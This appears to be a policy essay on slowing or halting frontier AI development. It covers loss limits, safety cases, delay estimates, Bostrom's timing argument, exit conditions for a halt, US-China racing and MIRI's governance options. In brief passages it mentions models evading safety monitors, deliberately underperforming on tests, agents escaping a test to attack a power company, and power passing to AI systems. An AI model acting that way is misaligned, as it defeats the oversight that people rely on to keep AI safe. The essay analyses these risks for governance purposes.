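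Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on tasks. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

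| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit adopted in 2023 might therefore have done very little. A limit would do more now, because OpenAI's loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3.

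The second drawback Kaplan names is that companies could game the measure by raising the loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but catching subtler tricks might require reading the training code and data.

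The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A limit that steered companies toward this kind of training could in principle do more harm than good.

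Comparing companies is also difficult in practice. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models seem closer to any limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this by testing everyone's models on the same text, but Pachocki didn't say who that third party would be.

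Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss:

- how capable a model is after all its training
- whether it can evade safety monitors
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Embedded evaluators would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" and had called the neglect of later training a weakness, so the two disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries but would still support a loss limit, because if companies follow a flawed standard, everyone can work to improve it.

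### Requiring evidence of safety

Amodei's fifth principle makes progress depend on evidence of safety. This evidence is usually a safety case, a written argument that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors or an agency would judge it. If they found it unconvincing, the company would have to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns.

In theory this is the best of the four approaches, since it limits risk directly. A company with good evidence of safety could go faster, and a company that used a safer but less efficient method would be rewarded for it. Lifland and colleagues describe a version in which assessors cap each company's risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That adds up to about 11 percent a year, so the limit is less strict than it sounds.

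Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this approach would work yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might end up approving dangerous work. If the auditors were honest and no company could make a convincing case, the rule would amount to a halt above the threshold.

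Westover also thinks this approach slows development too late, when danger is already close. Below the threshold, companies can keep discovering better training methods at full speed, and someone could steal and misuse those methods even if the companies never built a dangerous model themselves.

### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used it to estimate the effect of waiting periods:

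| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The first row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The second assumes the 14-day wait stays in place throughout the acceleration. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for superintelligence and got delays of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Since they used the same model, their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

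The delay can exceed the length of the wait because each generation of models starts from a slower one. Suppose, much more simply than in the AI Futures Project's model, that research speed is proportional to the ability of the model doing the research. Ability then grows exponentially, at a rate $k$ without a waiting period and a lower rate $g$ with one. If the wait lasts $d$ days, the model in use is behind the newest one by a factor of $e^{gd}$, so

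$$g = k\,e^{-gd}$$

If ability would otherwise double every 180 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 218 days. The total delay reaches nearly four months after three doublings and keeps growing, but progress continues to accelerate.

Anthropic's other measure gains much less time. The company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this estimate is probably slightly low.

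A six-week delay to pretraining sets progress back by only a few days because pretraining is only one part of the work. Staff can still run smaller experiments, look for better methods and apply more reinforcement learning to existing models, which can also help with the research. The delayed run then starts with better methods. If training efficiency triples every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, six weeks of research make the run about 13 percent more efficient, so it needs less computing power to reach the same result. The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself.

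Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may hurt Anthropic a lot in competition with OpenAI and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, although another commenter argued that whistleblowers could hold the company to Amodei's public statement.

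### Whether a slowdown can replace a halt

Amodei offers pacing as an alternative to stopping. The estimates suggest that his main speed limit, as first set, would add much less time than the extra year or two he hopes for. An agency could lengthen the wait, and his other principles might add more delay, so the shortfall isn't a decisive objection, but it makes the plan depend heavily on how strict the agency is later.

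Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international deal. If negotiations failed, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. On this view, a slowdown is a fallback or an intermediate step. The August plan from Lifland and colleagues starts with a temporary pause, which they believe the government could require almost immediately, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.

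The same enforcement system can slow AI progress, with a research cap of 20 percent, or largely stop it, with a cap of zero. An auditor needs much the same logs and access for both, so a government that enforced a mild cap would acquire part of what MIRI calls an off switch. This is probably the best reason for supporters of a halt to back a slowdown they consider too weak, though they would still have to persuade the government to lower the cap to zero.

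Other critics suspect that pacing could make a halt less likely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei gives no real argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while setting a safety standard that is still woefully inadequate. If the public and Congress took that standard as proof that the problem was under control, they might lose interest in anything stronger.

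There isn't much evidence either way yet. Amodei clearly wants to avoid a halt, but he is also asking for a law that would let the government block his own company's models, an odd request if he only wanted to look careful. Larsen and colleagues considered whether a loss limit might crowd out better measures and decided that the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs that risk. A harder case would arise if companies adopted Pachocki's limit, reached it, and still couldn't meet the monitoring milestone, because they would then have to stop pretraining more capable models until they met it, or abandon the limit.

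## How long a halt should last and what the delay costs

The 2023 letter called for a pause of six months, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A delay of either length may lower the chance of catastrophe by giving people more time to make advanced AI safe. But it also postpones what more capable AI could bring, including economic growth and new medicines, and some people whom those medicines would have saved will die in the meantime.

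### Bostrom's argument for short delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This shocked some readers because Bostrom had done much to make superintelligence a subject of serious concern. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them.

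The analysis covers only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today has a chance $x$ of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as

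$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, it would be 33 percent.

So far the choice is between launching now and never launching. A delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk. Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence (1/40), $m_1$ the risk afterward (1/1,400), and $k$ the rate at which safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people should wait until that chance has fallen to

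$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

If the chance falls by 10 percent a year, $k$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is about 19 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent should therefore wait only eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other cases:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
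| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, even a long delay reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

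The results change when Bostrom adds more realistic preferences. If a 20 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. Also assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good cuts the best delay to zero, and adding that people care less about each additional year of life raises it to 1.1 years. Discounting matters far more when research is slow. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

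Bostrom also expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for almost four months, 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. A 20 percent starting risk then justifies a pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

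### Objections to the framing

One problem is that a constant annual risk of 1/40 means 2.5 percent of people die every year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to nearly the same rate. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most deaths come toward the end of that period, so fewer people would die during a short delay than Bostrom's model assumes.

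With an annual death rate of 0.75 percent in Bostrom's formula, $p^*$ falls from 19 percent to 6 percent, and the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. That estimate is somewhat too long, because people alive today will age during the delay and their death rate will rise. But even at 1 percent a year, the best delay would be between eight and nine years. Correcting the death rate matters much less when safety research is fast.

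A more common objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at risk. In the forum discussion of the paper, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. (By Bostrom's simplest calculation, a chance of about 3 percent would have been enough.) Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse considering only people alive now as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter defended it, arguing that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

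Carlsmith does a similar calculation for civilization as a whole. Suppose that threats other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 percent chance per year of ending civilization or permanently ruining its future, and that safe superintelligence would remove them. A delay then improves humanity's long-term prospects if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For people alive now, the threshold is closer to 0.75 points. Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. The answer could change if other dangers grew during the delay, for example because existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

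People who care about future generations can still accept some risk. In an earlier model of humanity's choice, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble. Binder also warned that selfish actors should be willing to take even larger risks.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being rather than what they want, and never mentions consent, which a surgeon would seek before operating. Häggström would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can work out the trade-offs without settling who should decide. This is reasonable, but it means that his results don't entitle a company to take the gamble on everyone's behalf.

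### A simple model of the trade

A smaller model shows more clearly what the disagreement is about. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the chance of catastrophe after $T$ years of delay be

$$p(T) = p_0 e^{-kT}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting risk and $k$ is again the rate of safety progress. Success is worth $V$, and each year of delay costs $c$. The expected value of waiting $T$ years is then $V(1 - p(T)) - cT$. A little more delay lowers the risk at a rate of $k\,p(T)$ per year, so it is worth continuing while

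$$k\,p(T)\,V > c$$

With $p_0$ = 20 percent, $k$ = 0.2 and $c$ equal to 1 percent of $V$, the gain from further delay exceeds its cost until the risk falls to 5 percent, which takes $\ln(4)/0.2$, or about 6.9 years. With $k$ = 0.05 instead, the gain equals the cost at the start and is smaller from then on, so the best delay is zero.

| Rate of safety progress $k$ | Best delay | Risk when the halt ends | Net gain from the halt, as a share of $V$ |
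|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 20% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 10% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 6.9 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| 0.4 | 5.2 years | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 1% | 16.0% |

Doubling $k$ from 0.1 to 0.2 happens to leave the best length unchanged, but it makes the halt more than two and a half times as valuable. The value of a halt therefore depends on what institutions do with the time, and reforming them can make a halt worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. If companies moved their safety researchers to other work once the race stopped, $k$ could be close to zero, and the halt would be mostly wasted. If governments paid for safety research, gave outside researchers access to the models and built an agency that could judge the results, $k$ would probably be much higher.

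People also disagree about $c$. With $k$ still at 0.2, the best delay would be about 18 years at Carlsmith's 0.1 percent and a little over two years at the 2.5 percent implied by Bostrom's death rate. A halt also has political drawbacks, separate from its effects on medicine and growth. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) covers a November 2026 panel where Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training and Max Hodak objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Carlsmith also worries that enforcing a halt could concentrate power dangerously in one country or coalition.

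### Whether safety research needs more capable models

If researchers can't learn much more until they have better models to study, $k$ will be low during a halt. Bostrom's safety windfall and Amodei's case against a pause in 2023 both depend on this idea. But most proposals for a halt would let researchers keep today's models, which Amodei does consider worth studying. It is unclear how long those models would remain useful. Researchers would probably make the easiest discoveries first, and some of their methods might fail on much more capable systems. Both points suggest that the first few years of a halt would be worth more than later ones.

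Carlsmith hopes AI can do most of the safety research, because human researchers are few and slow. A halt would then have to leave researchers enough computing power and AI capable enough to help. A ban on nearly all AI work would gain time but prevent what Carlsmith considers the best use of that time. Supporters of such a ban would reply that safety research can also make AI more capable, and that a simple ban is easier to enforce. Carlsmith accepts that a simple ban might still be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough.

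Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, because they doubt that even the most brilliant people alive could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, apply them, and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Copying human brains into software could speed up the last step, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on that. This plan doesn't fit the simple model well, because $k$ might be close to zero for many years and then rise sharply, so ending the halt before that rise would waste most of the delay.

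### Stored-up chips and ideas

A halt could also make resuming AI development more dangerous. If the world's stock of AI chips grew tenfold during the halt and training methods became ten times as efficient, the first large training run afterward could be effectively 100 times as large as any before the halt. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In an extreme case, the halt might last until anyone could build dangerous AI on a home computer.

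In *yams's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, yams replies that AI progress itself has caused much of the growth in chip manufacturing. Companies order more chips, and even restart nuclear power plants, because they expect to train and sell better models. A halt would remove part of that demand, so fewer chips would pile up.

How much a halt reduces demand for chips would depend on how long investors expect it to last. If they expect it to end in six months, they have good reason to keep funding data centers. A long or open-ended halt would discourage them more, although companies would still need chips to run existing models for their customers. Researchers would keep developing new ideas however long the halt lasted, unless it also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

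Governments could also avoid a jump by lifting the restrictions gradually. Carlsmith argues for imagining a process in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes as before. The stockpiled chips would still exist, but nobody could legally use all of them at once.

### Whether a halt might never end

Bostrom lists a short moratorium turning into a permanent ban among the ways a pause could backfire. He describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. When the date for resuming arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still some way off, so the people in charge decide to wait a little longer. Their successors do the same. Decision-makers who are neither very old nor very ill also have less to lose from waiting than many of the people they represent. Competition would normally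 prevent this, but a single international body with broad discretion over timing could put off resuming indefinitely.

The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum, and the industry might find it very hard to raise as much money again. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

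Katja Grace, an AI researcher known for surveys of expert opinion, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argues that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget a technology as valuable as AI is supposed to be. Grace thinks people who want to press ahead now, in case later generations never do, trust themselves too much and their successors too little. Grace also thinks stopping too little is far more dangerous than stopping too much. Even badly designed regulation would often just slow AI down by accident, which Grace believes does little harm by comparison.

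Grace is probably right that a permanent stop is unlikely, because countries and companies would have strong reasons to resume, and gradually improving chips and methods would make resuming cheaper. wolajacy's argument makes a long slump after a pause seem plausible, but investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the fear of a sudden jump when a halt ends, because a collapse in investment during the halt would leave fewer unused chips. Critics can't give full weight to both dangers at once, although new ideas could still accumulate while investment fell.

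As a rough estimate, the halt in the simple model's main example remains worthwhile as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 9 percent. This threshold assumes that never building superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe. Most people would presumably disagree, since everyone would still be alive and able to change their minds.

Grace's claim about the stakes is more convincing for future generations than for people alive now. Postponing superintelligence by 20 years would be a small loss over human history, but many old and sick people could lose their only chance of a cure.

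### Deciding when to resume

A halt needs an exit condition that people can apply and that roughly tracks the danger. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set time limits or rules for how a country may leave.

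Finke rates several possible conditions, assuming that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training:

| Condition for raising the cap | How well it tracks the risk | How easy it is to verify | How much freedom it leaves governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium |
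| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced far enough | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke considers tracking the risk most important, which favors the last condition. But nobody has a good definition of "far enough". Signatories could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the council's estimates because they disagree with it about which risks matter or how cautious to be.

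Another option is to give the council narrower technical questions, such as whether researchers can explain everything that contributes to a model's output, or whether determined attackers can still get harmful answers out of it. But even a clear test can give a misleading result. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

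Carlsmith thinks it can be too strict to require formal proof or overwhelming agreement that AI is safe before anyone resumes, because waiting has risks of its own. Advocates of a halt sometimes want such a standard, and the Future of Life Institute's demand for "broad scientific consensus" comes close to it. Carlsmith's argument suggests that the council should also estimate how much another year would reduce the danger. If safety research has stalled with the risk at 3 percent, continuing the halt may not help unless someone has a better plan for using the time.

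Whoever makes this judgment will need confidential information about how developers train their models. Carlsmith thinks a national regulator could handle this information much as aviation regulators handle aircraft designs. An international body would have a harder time, since the United States would expect any secrets it shared with Chinese officials to reach Chinese developers, and China would have the same worry about American officials. Carlsmith sees this as a serious obstacle to any agreement that lets development resume in stages.

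Some groups would push to end a halt and others to prolong it. AI companies would have a strong financial incentive to meet the exit condition, whether or not their models were safe. If the end date were fixed, they could buy chips and prepare training runs in advance, and focus their lobbying on the vote to renew. If the halt could end only after a period without incidents, opponents of AI could cause incidents on purpose. If it could end only once a global project included a particular country, that country could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

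Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for easing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The signatories would then vote on the conditions, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of catching up.

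Postponing the choice of conditions makes an agreement easier to sign, and negotiators would know more after five years of research. But the agreement lapses unless its members act, so a government that wants to resume development may only have to refuse every proposal. In the main example above, the risk after five years would still be 7.4 percent and another year's halt would do more good than harm, but a single government could prevent the extension. If an open-ended halt needed unanimous consent to end, one government could prolong it long after the danger had passed. Finke suggests a possible compromise, in which moving to the next phase would require only the agreement of a chosen group of signatories.

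## Whether rivals would stop too and what enforcement would require

Probably the most common objection to a halt is that China might take the lead if the United States stopped developing AI and China didn't. The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is and how well each can check what the other is doing.

### When each side would race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to stop or to race toward superintelligence. As an illustration with invented numbers, a country gets 100 points for building it first, 20 for coming second, and 60 if both stop and share the benefits later. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race also carries a risk $p$ of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table gives the average result for the United States, then for China, at two levels of risk:

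| | China stops (risk 10%) | China races (risk 10%) | China stops (risk 60%) | China races (risk 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 | 60, 60 | 8, 40 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 | 40, 8 | 24, 24 |

At a 10 percent risk, the United States does better by racing than by stopping, whatever China does. Racing gets the United States 90 rather than 60 if China stops, and 54 rather than 18 if China races. China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 54, although each would get 60 if both stopped.

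At 60 percent, the United States still does better by racing if China races, but it now prefers to stop if China stops. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it can end with both countries stopping or both racing. The preference switches above 40 percent, where the lone racer's expected value, $100(1-p)$, is less than the 60 it would get if both stopped.

Whether governments race to develop AI depends on how large each believes the risk to be. If one puts it at 10 percent and the other at 60, the first will race, and the second will then race too.

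Below 40 percent, an agreement holds only if cheating is likely to fail. Let $d$ be the chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to resume the race on equal terms. Cheating is then worth $(1-p)(100-40d)$ on average, so keeping the agreement is better when

$$d > \frac{100 - 60/(1-p)}{40}$$

At a 25 percent risk, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheating in time, and at a 10 percent risk, 83 percent. Penalties lower the share they need to catch. If sanctions left a caught cheater with 30 points instead of 54, catching half would be enough even at a 10 percent risk.

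When the risk is above 40 percent, neither side wants to cheat if its rival has really stopped, but each still needs reassurance that the other will stop. At a 50 percent risk, a country should stop only if it is at least 67 percent confident that the other will. At 60 percent, it needs only 44 percent confidence. Inspections of declared data centers could provide much of this confidence, though secret sites and research are harder to check.

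Stopping while a rival races makes sense only if joining in would enormously increase the danger. If China racing alone carried a 20 percent risk, the United States would get 16 points by staying out, and racing would leave it worse off only if its entry pushed the risk above about 73 percent. For someone nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, though, every outcome of a race is worth close to zero, so it hardly matters who wins.

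### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. In May 2026, NIST put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could widen the gap to nine months.

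The lead may be smaller by other measures. According to Epoch AI, the best models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) describes a Chinese model that matched an American one within 93 days, though it still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

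Some reports put the gap in scores at only about 3 percent, including Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) and Chinese state media outlet China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But a small difference in scores can take months to close, and an overall score can hide big differences in particular abilities. In a British and American government test of cyberattack ability in July, China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A reasonable overall estimate of the gap between released models is four to nine months, but the true gap could be different because companies also have unreleased models.

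A country with a lead may prefer racing to a mutual halt. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race with China, and the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The United States then gets about 76 points from racing, compared with 60 if both stop. Better inspections can't change this preference, because the United States would rather race even if China never cheated. To prefer a halt, it would have to believe the risk was above about 29 percent or get better terms. China, with a 20 percent chance of winning, would get only about 32 points from racing, so it should be much keener on a deal.

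### Stopping alone or together

If Anthropic stopped alone, its American rivals would probably pass it within a few months, since Amodei says the leading companies are rarely further apart than that. Anthropic could keep studying its existing models, and its example might influence others, but it would lose revenue and probably staff. Several companies could agree to stop together, although competition law might make that difficult.

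A national halt would solve that problem by binding every American company at once. But at the recent pace, China would catch up in well under a year and then take the lead. Catching up might take longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation and American chips, because a halt would leave them no newer American models to copy. MIRI thinks a purely domestic pause could work if the United States were confident that other countries' AI wasn't yet a threat and used the pause as leverage for a global one. It thinks an international pause would probably be safer and politically easier.

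A joint halt by the United States and China would gain far more time than a unilateral one. Every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese developers are the closest competitors. Other countries would need years to catch up, especially if the two governments controlled the supply of chips. The main threats to the halt would then be secret projects and better training methods.

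### China's position

Chinese officials reacted angrily to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, describing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's news feature *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of confrontation and "malicious competition". His complaint leaves open whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

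Trump refused as well, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has taken a more measured tone and said AI must develop under human control. In the model, Trump's statements fit a country that races regardless of what its rival does.

Xi's statements are consistent with China having more to gain from a deal. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for U.S.-China coordination on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that China was worried about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. But a call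 for coordination is weak evidence that China is willing to stop. Xi did not offer to limit Chinese training or let American inspectors into Chinese data centers, which would be much stronger evidence.

The Chinese side is deeply distrustful too. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American restrictions, which they thought would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) argues that the two countries can work together on practical matters while they compete.

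### The incident hotline

After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found few details in the Chinese statement and no major breakthroughs at the summit.

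A hotline could help a lot after an accident. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But a hotline can't reveal whether either side is secretly training a model. Scher and colleagues put secure lines of communication early in their proposed steps toward a halt, well before any binding limits.

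Each country would also need to send both technical experts and policy officials to further talks, because neither group could negotiate a system of inspections alone. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at a 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

Trump and Xi also agreed at the November summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. He also said American labs needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips,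 including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### MIRI's four responses

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments could respond to advanced AI and rate each for four dangers. One danger is bad lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

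| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher prefer an off switch followed by a halt. Countries would build the capacity to stop AI projects before they needed to use it. Barnett and Scher expect this approach to be difficult to set up and to delay AI's benefits. They also call it an incomplete strategy, since somebody would still have to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

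**A US national project** would have the government race to superintelligence and use it to control AI development worldwide. The United States would have to keep its lead, guard its secrets and avoid a war with rivals trying to stop it, while building systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Measuring the lead would also be hard, because models may deliberately underperform on tests. MIRI's later summary adds that winning might not help, because power could pass to the AI systems.

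**Light regulation** leaves most decisions to companies. Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. They also expect companies to release very capable models for anyone to download, which could help terrorists make biological weapons. Some people would invest heavily in defenses, but Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

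**Mutual threats of sabotage** would keep AI weak because each country would fear an attack on its most advanced projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. This approach works best while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in large, visible buildings. If that changed, a country might miss a dangerous project. Any actual sabotage could also escalate into war.

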